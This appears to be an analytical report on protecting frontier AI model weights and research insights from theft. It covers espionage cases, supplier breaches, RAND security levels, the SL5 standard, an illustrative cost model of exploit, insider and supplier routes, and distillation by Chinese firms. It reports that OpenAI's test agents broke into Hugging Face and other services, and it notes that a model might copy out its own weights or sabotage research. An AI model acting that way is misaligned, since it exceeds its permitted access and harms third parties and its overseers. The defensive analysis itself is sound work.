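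A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria ruled that the prosecution hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

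The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, more than the zero to six months the sentencing guidelines suggested. Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. By comparison, Peter Williams got 87 months for selling his employer's exploit components to a Russian broker.

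Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" at the sentencing, but in the August ruling he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The earlier description is more worrying, because if a disorganised employee could keep uploading confidential files for a year, a trained agent in the same job could presumably have done better.

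Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see most of the documents. This didn't persuade the jury, and wide access within a company doesn't make a document public. But if the lawyers were right about the access, any of those people could have done what Ding did.

### Suppliers and restricted models

The Hacktron case was also an attack through a supplier, since the researchers got into Discourse's servers before they got into anything of OpenAI's. Pedhapati in effect advises attackers to look at the software that a developer's software depends on. An AI developer can review its own code thoroughly and still run an image library that it didn't choose and may not know about.

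In November 2025, OpenAI announced that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used one of OpenAI's websites. Mixpanel traced the break-in to phishing by text message and told OpenAI, which informed its customers. The data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some customers who build products on OpenAI's models, but no passwords, access keys or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

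The loss was minor, although a list of people who hold access keys to OpenAI's services is useful for further phishing. The two cases differ mainly in what the developer had entrusted to its supplier. Mixpanel held contact details, while the forum held tokens that opened employees' accounts. A developer often can't prevent a break-in at a supplier, but it can limit the data and tokens the supplier holds.

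Some intruders may want to use a model rather than steal it. AI developers offer their models' full hacking abilities only to approved customers, so an approved customer's account is valuable to a criminal. The security company ThreatDown says that criminals sell access to the kind of account Hacktron used, with prices starting at $800. The lowest price would fit within an amateur's $1,000 budget.

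ThreatDown's claim is evidence that people were offering stolen accounts for sale, but not that any particular break-in occurred. Buyers of such accounts sometimes receive nothing. Access to an account is also much less valuable than the weights, because the developer can close the account at any time. An intruder could try distillation while the access lasted, but would get only an imitation of the model.

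### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They reached a production database, and Hugging Face shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the intruders were its own models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had also got into an environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and an account at another service. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) puts the cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars, though some of that may be computing power it would otherwise have used for research.

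### How capable the attackers were

RAND's five grades of attacker fit most of these cases reasonably well:

| Case | Attacker | Likely grade | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee | OC3, as an insider | Designs for AI hardware and software |
| OpenAI, 2023 | One private individual, according to OpenAI | OC1 to OC2 | Staff discussions about technology |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Not publicly identified | OC2 to OC3 | Customers' contact details |
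| OpenAI, July 2026 | Three expert researchers | OC2 to OC3 | Employee accounts and a code repository |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's test agents | None fits | A production database |

Hacktron's case is the hardest to grade. Its token spending and time were within the limits for OC2, which assumes a single professional with several weeks and $10,000, but it had three people, and they were more skilled than OC2 assumes. The case suggests that AI lets people who already have the skills carry out some OC3 attacks within OC2 limits on time and money. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security, who reviewed Hacktron's report, goes further and thinks AI agents are enabling less skilled people to find such flaws. That is plausible, but this case can't demonstrate it because all three people were experts.

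Ding is in OC3 only because RAND puts insiders there. His access made exploits and hidden servers unnecessary, and it made up for the fact that, by the judge's account, he wasn't well organised.

None of these attacks required the resources of OC4, a routine operation by a leading state. In three of them, the attackers reached algorithmic insights or the code that contains them. This supports the view, held by the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, that weak attackers can obtain such insights. We don't know whether model weights are safe from the same attackers, because none of them is known to have tried to take any. States may also have attacked AI developers without our knowing, because their successful operations rarely become public.

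### Has a state stolen a frontier model?

Model weights have leaked before. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI developer, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so no one had to break into its network. Neither leak has any known connection to a state.

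No government or AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. A September 2026 CBS News report on the Hacktron case described such a theft as a years-old worry among researchers and cited no example. Ding, whose case is sometimes treated as Chinese state espionage, didn't take weights, and the court found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government.

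The lack of public reports is evidence against a theft only to the extent that a theft would be likely to become public. The developer would first have to notice it, and Google took more than a year to discover Ding's first uploads, even though he had sent the files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. The developer would then have to disclose it, and OpenAI kept the 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. A government that discovered the theft might keep it secret so that it could watch the thieves, and the thieves would have good reason to hide their use of the model.

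Suppose that developers would notice half of all state thefts of frontier models, and that 40 per cent of the thefts they noticed would be public by now. Any given theft would then have a 20 per cent chance of being publicly known. Someone who initially put the probability that a state had already stolen a frontier model at 30 per cent should lower it only to about 26 per cent because no such theft is publicly known (0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7)). These inputs are invented, but the estimate would hardly change unless the chance of publicity were much higher than 20 per cent.

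A lack of public reports is stronger evidence that no theft occurred when the suspected thief is a criminal, because an extortionist has to contact the victim and threaten to publish, and a seller has to advertise. If a theft had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, the lack of reports would lower an initial 30 per cent estimate that one had occurred to about 8 per cent. It is therefore fairly safe to believe that no ransomware group has been trying to sell a leading developer's newest model, but much less safe to believe that no intelligence service has a copy.

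## How well AI developers are protected against each grade of attacker

The lack of any publicly confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that frontier models are secure, so an assessor has to look at the defences themselves. RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a developer by the strongest attacker it could probably stop. A developer at SL3 should withstand OC3 operations, such as those of a criminal syndicate, but might not withstand OC4 operations, such as the routine operations of a leading state.

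### From ordinary precautions to shielded buildings

RAND defined the levels for model weights in 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since defined a parallel set for algorithmic insights, which assumes that the developer already protects its weights suitably and then adds further measures. Their summary gives a good idea of how the demands grow:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds |
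|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | An amateur, then a single professional | Security basics and normal industry practice |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders | Formal classification of secrets, a programme to detect malicious insiders, a divided network, checks on suppliers |
| SL4 and SL5 | A leading state's routine operations, then its top priorities | Isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

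The first two security levels barely disrupt work. Level three takes more effort, but a developer could probably reach it and still operate like a normal company. At levels four and five, security starts to determine how people do research.

To protect weights, RAND also includes copy-resistant interfaces at level three, which let staff and programs use a model without being able to read out the file that contains it. Most work with a model doesn't require unrestricted access to its weights, so these interfaces are one of the less disruptive ways to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login.

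A developer may protect different assets at different security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims to protect its weights at level four and its insights at level two because it thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. A single overall grade can therefore hide which asset is easiest to steal.

### What the main measures cost an attacker

Each of the main protective measures forces an attacker to spend more of some particular resource:

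| Measure | What the attacker needs more of |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights in a few central places | Time and skill for lateral movement |
| Giving few people access | Intelligence about staff, and effort to recruit or impersonate the right person |
| Limiting outgoing data | Time inside the network |
| Chips that keep weights encrypted in use | Flaws in hardware, or physical access to it |
| Isolated networks | People or equipment that can cross the gap |
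| Vetting and monitoring staff | Agents with convincing backgrounds, and patience |

**Central storage** gives an intruder fewer chances to reach the weights. If copies are on ten systems and an intruder has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting into each, the chance of reaching at least one copy is about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single system. A developer that sells access to its model needs more than one copy, but it can delete those left over from old experiments.

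**A limit on outgoing data** works even if nobody notices the intruder. It uses hardware at the network's boundary that cannot send data faster than a fixed rate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, relies on such a limit to protect the weights if other defences fail.

To make a one-terabyte model take a year to copy, the limit on outgoing data would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second. That is enough for about 8,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, which might be plenty for a team of researchers. But a service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 customers needs 20 megabytes per second, and an intruder who took over that whole connection could copy the weights in about 14 hours. The limit is therefore much more useful for a model that a company keeps for its own work than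 for one it sells. An intruder could also shrink the weights before copying them by storing each number less precisely, so a developer needs to set the limit somewhat lower to allow for this.

**Encryption in use** is harder than encrypting data on a disk or data sent over a cable, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The aim is to decrypt them only inside the AI chip, so that an intruder who controls the rest of the server can't read them. An attacker who escaped from a virtual machine would then still need a flaw in the chip, physical access to it, or a way to alter it in the factory.

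Today's chips don't fully provide this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for some of their isolation, and manufacturers don't claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Chips could check that operations run in an approved order, or developers could restrict the chips to a few large operations checked in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware to guard weights where existing protected processing is insufficient, such as in highly sensitive national security work.

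**An isolated network** has no outside connection, so an attacker can't get in with a stolen password or an exploit for an internet-facing device. The attacker instead has to go through an employee, a contaminated delivery or a tampered component. States are good at this, and RAND's experts thought a top-priority operation would probably still make useful progress, so isolation alone probably doesn't reach level five.

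Vetting makes it slower to place or recruit an agent, and a rule that two people must approve any copying of weights makes a lone agent less useful. If 0.5 per cent of the relevant staff were spies, as Dean guesses in his forecast, two people picked at random would both be spies about one time in 40,000. Spies would try to choose their partners, so rotating the pairs helps.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

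The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three. EconoTimes, in a second-hand account, adds that the newspaper described their systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. EconoTimes doesn't say who carried out the reviews, when they did so, or whether the grade covers insights as well as weights. *Anthropic und OpenAI* (Dobler, 2026), a German news item, also reports that the companies lack protection against state hackers, but it draws on the same Financial Times article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

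*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, likewise puts frontier AI companies in general at roughly level three. The article was written without access to the companies' networks, but the grade is consistent with what is publicly known. OpenAI's insights were probably protected below level three in July, when Hacktron's researchers reached the company's code repository with about the resources of an OC2 or OC3 attacker.

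The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating how a group of users had got "unauthorised access" to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the group used a contractor's access to get in, in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Neither source reports a theft of weights. The incident shows that people can use an outside firm's access to get around a restriction that the developer considered important.

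Both companies have published safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set the safety measures a model requires according to its abilities and risks. RAND argues that such policies work only if people outside the company also understand how much protection the promised measures provide. Encrypting weights or restricting access could be part of level two or level four, depending on how the company does it and what other measures it takes. A regulator therefore learns more from knowing which attackers a policy doesn't protect against than from knowing how many measures it lists. If the reported grades are right, neither company's current defences protect against capable states, whatever the companies have promised for later.

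Security staff from both companies have contributed to plans for much stronger protection. Thiergart and colleagues thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Dane Stuckey, who heads OpenAI's security team, among others, for their help with the SL5 standard. This doesn't imply that the two men endorse everything in the standard or that either company has committed to adopting it.

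### What level five would require

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published the first version of its standard in March 2026. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including security engineers from AI developers and government specialists. The standard contains 43 controls, which supplement an existing NIST catalogue. They cover only things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a vetting programme, so a developer would need many other controls.

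The task force wants developers to be able to operate at level five by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. This would let a company put off the most disruptive restrictions until it had a model that justified them.

The standard is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. At that point, the company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption matters because a model without outside customers doesn't need to be online, which removes the main obstacle to isolating it.

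Research and training would take place on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights would be kept in more restricted areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only code that the developer had tested and digitally signed could run there, and hardware would limit what could leave. AI models could still run experiments on the wider isolated network, where code wouldn't need full human review but would have few permissions.

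The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They would have no windows unless safety codes required them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Staff would enter through double doors that admit one person at a time. Computers leak faint electromagnetic signals that a well-equipped spy can pick up, so the racks holding the most sensitive models would need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

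A developer could connect buildings on the isolated network by cable, with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series at each end. An attacker who found a flaw in one device would still need a flaw in the other. This should make an attack considerably more expensive, but the task force isn't sure that even several such devices could protect a long-distance connection from a top state.

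Staff would be divided into five tiers by what they could access. Those in the highest tier would have to pass interviews and background checks, accept close monitoring, and be screened again every 13 months. Only they could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would always have to do so in groups of at least two. Everyone else, including repair technicians, would need an escort and would have to leave a record of what they did.

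Some of what the standard requires doesn't exist yet. Developers have to persuade chip makers to add security features before a chip's design is final, so a request made this year won't change chips already in production. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has prepared to manipulate a model, so even an isolated lab could be sabotaged through the data it imports. The standard requires developers to isolate outside data and screen it before use, but the best available screening wouldn't stop a sophisticated attacker, according to the standard itself.

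The standard also notes that a model itself might try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out. Many defences against spies would also help against this, but the first version includes no measures specifically for it.

### What it would do to research speed

The task force doesn't quantify the loss of speed, but some effects are easy to foresee. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. A researcher with a new idea for examining a model's internal workings would have to submit code for testing and signing, wait for the result, and perhaps start again because of a typo. If each cycle took a day, ten small corrections would take two working weeks. Some of this work is safety research, so strong security could slow the study of a model's risks as well as the development of its abilities.

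Training across several sites might become impossible, because anything that exceeded an enclave's outgoing limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites exchanging training updates this way once a day. Sites that would otherwise exchange updates every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one. Developers would need either a new training method or one very large building with enough electricity.

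Developers can reduce the delays by running programs that need large amounts of data inside the enclave, and by having a model send out only its conclusions, not its intermediate reasoning. The model could also plan an experiment and have less sensitive models carry it out elsewhere. These rules might slow automated research less than human research, because AI agents don't have to travel to a secure room or leave their phones outside.

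A harder problem is that level-five protection may not be ready in time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself, and OpenAI expected automated researchers by 2028. If Amodei is right, the first model that needs level five could arrive before the buildings and chips meant to protect it. Companies have often been wrong about such dates, but a security plan that works only if progress is slower than expected isn't very reassuring.

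### A data centre for finished models

A finished model is easier to protect than one that researchers are still changing. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built level-five facilities that would run only trained models. Researchers wouldn't constantly need to install new code, so the software could stay fixed, and engineers could examine a small system thoroughly.

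The design divides each facility into separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow information to travel in only one direction. A diode on the incoming connection would let questions in but give an intruder no way to send data back along the same cable. Answers still have to get out, so a diode can't replace a limit on outgoing data. Engineers would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important components, and the rules by which the parts exchange data, follow their specifications. Such proofs can't catch errors in the specifications themselves or reveal a bribed technician.

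RAND says such centres can be built now with proven technology. This seems more optimistic than the SL5 standard, which requires chip features that don't exist yet, but the two plans serve different purposes. A facility with limited connections, fixed software and hardly any visitors can avoid many of the problems of a research laboratory. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions make it unsuitable for many other uses.

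The secure data centre also would not protect a model before it arrived. An attacker could steal the weights from the site where the model was trained, without having to attack the data centre. A government that ordered such a facility for a commercial model would have to check where every earlier copy had been.

### Why algorithmic insights are harder to guard

The measures that protect weights best rely on the weights being large, so they do less to protect insights, which can be tiny. At 32 kilobytes per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes a year. The 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding reportedly took from Google would take about 12 hours at 100 kilobytes a page, and a single useful idea would take less than a second.

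Valuable insights can be small and simple. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, a central idea behind modern language models, which someone could have leaked in a casual conversation. Encrypting the code would not have prevented such a leak.

Outsiders can infer some insights without an intrusion. A model's answers, speed or published test results may reveal something about how it works. For example, once OpenAI and others had released models that reason at length before answering, rivals knew that the approach worked and could try to reproduce it, even though the developers could keep the details secret.

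This is largely why the study's experts thought even the weakest attackers could obtain some insights. Only 20 experts took part, and they answered yes or no for each of the 44 attack vectors, so their ratings don't give precise probabilities. But the ratings suggest that a developer with excellent network security could still lose its methods to an amateur with the right personal contacts.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. If spies are a tenth as common as Dean guesses, a company with 1,000 relevant staff has about a 39 per cent chance of employing one, but a group of 50 has only a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. Dividing the 1,000 staff into 20 groups of 50 does not make the company less likely to employ a spy, but the spy will normally know only one group's secrets.

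Dividing knowledge also makes research slower and more expensive. Two groups may unknowingly repeat the same failed experiment, or an engineer may work on a problem that a colleague has already solved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for insights than for weights, because insights appear in so many conversations and documents. At the highest security levels, researchers might have to accept restrictions on whom they talk to and where they travel, and some would presumably prefer to work for a competitor.

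This treatment is best reserved for insights that will stay useful for years. If a rival is likely to discover the same method within a month, restricting it may hurt the company more than losing it would. But a company can't always tell which of its ideas will last, and an insight that seems minor may later complete another one.

### Could any developer keep out a top state?

There are good reasons to doubt that AI developers can protect themselves against the most capable attackers. RAND assumes that leading states use methods unknown to outside specialists, so a developer can't test its defences against all of them. Institutions with strict vetting have also lost closely guarded secrets. Peter Williams sold exploit components from a defence contractor he helped to run, and tools from the US National Security Agency leaked in 2017. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights against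 the best attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

The more optimistic reply is that a defender doesn't have to anticipate every method. If a device limits the only cable out of a building to 32 kilobytes per second, a secret exploit won't make the cable faster. An attacker would have to tamper with the device, carry a drive out of the building or find some unintended way to transmit data. The standard therefore combines the limit with shielding, searches for tampering and rules against working alone. Each of these can fail, but an attacker has to defeat several of them without being caught.

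People also mean different things by protection. Thiergart and colleagues say only that level five could plausibly stop a top-priority operation, which is a much weaker claim than saying nobody could ever get in. Defences can be worthwhile even if they sometimes fail. If a $1 billion operation has an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected cost per success is $1.25 billion. Reducing the chance to 10 per cent raises that to $10 billion, at which point a state might prefer to train its own model. This argument is weaker for a state that can't get enough chips, or that thinks a few months' lead is worth almost any price.

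On the available evidence, a small, isolated facility could plausibly protect a finished model from most operations by a top state, although nobody has publicly demonstrated this. It is much less plausible that a company could do the same while it trains new models, lets thousands of people discuss its methods and serves millions of customers.

### What governments could add

A private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a state can. The SL5 standard asks staff to complete a long disclosure form based on the one used for US security clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use. It may therefore find nothing wrong with an applicant who is already known to an intelligence agency. Thiergart and colleagues regard their scheme as the best a private company can do and leave open whether it is good enough.

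Governments could help by sharing what they know about applicants and attackers, or by giving developers classified contracts that allow proper clearances. Government contractors can also use encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to a higher standard than commercial ones, and can get some components from trusted chip factories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that developers may need support from the national security community to reach level four as well as level five, at least for protecting insights.

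Government help would also create problems. AI developers employ many foreign nationals, and a clearance system designed for citizens might exclude some of their best researchers. The task force has not settled how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard. It also questions whether the necessary monitoring is feasible in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. New legal powers could allow this monitoring, but employees might reasonably object to their employer watching them more closely.

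Closer ties would also give the government more influence over the developer. A company that relies on the government for clearances and equipment would find it harder to refuse other requests, and foreign customers may worry that the government can see their data. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable its newest models for everyone gives developers reason to worry about depending more on the government.

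Independent inspection might be a less intrusive first step. Under the draft standard, a company's own security chief or site manager can certify that a building meets the requirements, and the task force asks whether this gives real assurance compared with government accreditation. Someone whose employer has just spent a great deal of money on a building will be under pressure to approve it. An outside inspector could check the walls, the locks and the limit on outgoing data without running the laboratory or reading its research.

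## A worked estimate for one AI developer

Tarnbrook is an imaginary AI developer with protection close to level three. It sells access to its newest model over the internet, and the model's weights take up one terabyte. All the success rates and costs given for Tarnbrook are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real company. They show how such a calculation works and which inputs matter most.

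### The exploit route

An attacker who relies on exploits has to get through four stages:

| Stage | Chance of success if the earlier stages worked |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 0.8 |
| Gaining an administrator's permissions | 0.6 |
| Reaching the machines that hold the weights | 0.5 |
| Copying the weights out | 0.5 |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12. The attacker has at least an even chance at every stage but still fails about seven times in eight. The multiplication works only because each rate assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. An attacker skilled enough to become an administrator is probably also better than average at finding the weights, so multiplying rates from separate studies of all attackers would give too low a result.

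Each attempt costs $1.2 million. Exploits account for $1 million of that, and the other $200,000 would pay five people for about three months. With a 12% chance of success per attempt, the expected cost of one success is $1.2 million / 0.12, or $10 million.

That figure is an average, so an attacker with $10 million can't be sure of getting the weights. The money pays for eight attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent (1 − 0.88⁸). Five attempts would cost $6 million, and the chance would be 47 per cent (1 − 0.88⁵).

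Small errors in the rates change the result a lot because the estimate multiplies the rates together. The expected cost falls to $5.3 million if all four rates are 0.1 higher and rises to $21 million if they are all 0.1 lower. Few assessors could know any of these rates to within 0.1, so the estimate can only distinguish a $10 million attack from a $100 million one.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs new exploits for every attempt. If the same exploits keep working, the attacker pays $1 million once and then $200,000 per attempt, and the expected cost falls to $2.7 million. Tarnbrook can make reuse harder by investigating failed attacks and getting the flaws fixed.

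Now suppose that exploits become ten times cheaper, which is plausible given what AI models can already do. An attempt then costs $300,000. The expected cost of a success falls only fourfold, to $2.5 million, because the attacker still has to pay the team. If Tarnbrook then halves the attacker's success rate at any one stage, the expected cost rises to $5 million. It would have to halve the rate at two stages to get back to $10 million.

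RAND's budget ceilings are $1 million for an OC3 operation, such as a criminal syndicate's, and $10 million for OC4, a leading state's routine operation:

| Situation | Expected cost of one success | Attempts OC3 can afford | Chance that one works | Attempts OC4 can afford | Chance that one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits at full price | $10 million | 0 | None | 8 | 64% |
| Exploits ten times cheaper | $2.5 million | 3 | 32% | 33 | 99% |
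| Cheaper exploits, one stage halved | $5 million | 3 | 17% | 33 | 87% |

An OC2 attacker, with $10,000, can't pay for an attempt in any of these cases, and an OC5 operation, with up to $1 billion, could pay for hundreds. Cheaper exploits make the most difference to the syndicate, whose chance rises from zero to almost one in three, whereas the state could already afford the attack.

### An insider or a supplier instead

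The attacker could also recruit an employee or break in through one of Tarnbrook's suppliers. For the insider, the rates below are the chances that the employee agrees and keeps quiet, can reach the weights, and gets a copy out. For the supplier, they are the chances of breaking into the supplier, getting from there into Tarnbrook's network, reaching the weights, and copying them out.

| Route | Cost per attempt | Success rates | Overall chance | Expected cost of one success |
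|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | $1.2 million | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.12 | $10 million |
| Recruited insider | $250,000 | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.05 | $5 million |
| Compromised supplier | $600,000 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.04 | $15 million |

The insider route is the cheapest way to steal Tarnbrook's weights, at $5 million, even though an attempt is less than half as likely to work as one with exploits. The exploit route costs $10 million, but it will become the cheapest when exploit prices drop and bring it down to $2.5 million.

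The choice of which stage to strengthen now matters. With cheap exploits, halving the attacker's chance of getting into the network raises the exploit route to $5 million, level with the insider. Any further work on the gateway would then be wasted, because the attacker would recruit somebody. But every thief has to get a terabyte out, so halving the chance of that raises all three routes, to $5 million for exploits, $10 million for an insider and $30 million for a supplier. (The measure would have to cover portable drives as well as the network, or the insider would hardly notice it.)

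The supplier route may cost less than estimated because one break-in can yield many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group, broke into one online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. If an attacker recouped half the cost from other victims, the supplier route into Tarnbrook would cost $7.5 million instead of $15 million.

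### What a stolen copy is worth

Five million dollars is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a thief doesn't save the whole training cost. The theft is worth at most what the thief would otherwise have to pay for similar abilities, and only for as long as the stolen model stays ahead of the alternatives. Some states that can afford the theft may therefore not attempt it.

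The thief also needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to leaked comments in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. By contrast, ten chips would hold Tarnbrook's weights, assuming 100 gigabytes of memory per chip, and a few more would leave room for the calculations. An intelligence agency could therefore run a stolen model on a single rack, and 16,000 chips could run roughly a thousand copies. That isn't enough to serve the whole of China, but a shortage of chips still limits training far more than use. American export controls on chips therefore make stolen weights more valuable to a Chinese developer.

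A thief could also use the copy to train other models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* warns that this "take and transfer" approach would let Chinese developers get around the chip controls. The thief could query the model without limit, and the developer couldn't cut off access. Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights alone wouldn't reveal much about how to do the research, but he thinks anyone who got them would probably have taken many of the methods as well.

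A stolen copy of a model's weights loses value quickly. Researchers think Chinese AI is three to six months behind the best American models, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. If a thief takes four months to copy the weights to avoid notice, a Chinese developer that started four months behind could have caught up with the stolen model by the time the copy is complete. Stealing a model well before its release would avoid this problem.

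A thief could also sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that other states might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts that stolen weights have much financial value. At $100 million, a thief who expects to spend $10 million would break even with a 10 per cent chance of finding a buyer. A criminal's chance may well be lower, because few buyers could run the model and fewer would trust the seller.

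The weights most worth stealing belong to models that outsiders can't use. In testimony to the commission that advises the US Congress on China, Lohn (2026) said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. He added that China can't test Anthropic's Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it can do. AI developers also hold a backlog of thousands of software flaws found by their models, which would be useful to an intelligence service even without the model. Limits on outgoing data would do little to protect such a list.

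### Distillation as a cheaper route

In September 2026, the US agencies CISA (which handles civilian cybersecurity), the NSA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) on an industrial scale. The agencies said the six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

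The companies disguised their requests by spreading them across pools of accounts and sending them through resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost because it leaves out the cost of the data. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop models. The agencies were more cautious about the state's role and said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development of AI.

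Anthropic published its own counts the same month. They cover different periods, so they don't rank the companies reliably:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

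Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost $15 million at an assumed 10 cents each, more than the expected cost of stealing Tarnbrook's weights. But Alibaba didn't have to break into a network, and it got usable data every day instead of a one-in-eight chance of a complete model. Some companies may also have passed part of the cost on to customers. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of those customers was probably linked to the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance data on a single person, and that data went to Anthropic, an American company.

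How much of China's progress this explains is disputed. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimates that without distillation, the three-to-six-month gap could almost double. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has no obvious reason to play the problem down.

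Several people who work on or follow open models think the effect of distillation has been oversold. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, writes that developers mostly use another model's answers to get a new model started on reasoning, with datasets of around a million prompts. Long further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. As that stage grows, he argues, distillation contributes less to the final performance. He also says the strongest model often isn't the best one to distil from. He thought the requests that appeared to supply data for reinforcement learning were too few to matter much, but he wrote this in August, before Anthropic published its larger counts.

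Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues instead that Chinese companies copy American models because it is much cheaper and easier than paying human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, as Western developers do. If they lost access to those models, they could hire experts of their own. DeepSeek has also shown that a model can learn to reason without worked examples, though less efficiently. Beren's own company distils other models, so he knows the practice at first hand and has some interest in defending it. Interconnected, in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, likewise expects that losing the ability to distil would be a temporary setback, and worst for independent companies.

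Both sides accept that distillation saves time and money, and neither claims that it can replace research or chips, so they disagree less than their language suggests. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, also found that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities. Khan's three to six months seems a reasonable upper estimate of the lead that distillation gives, though it is one expert's judgement. Stolen weights would give a Chinese developer a lead of about the same length, at a much higher risk.

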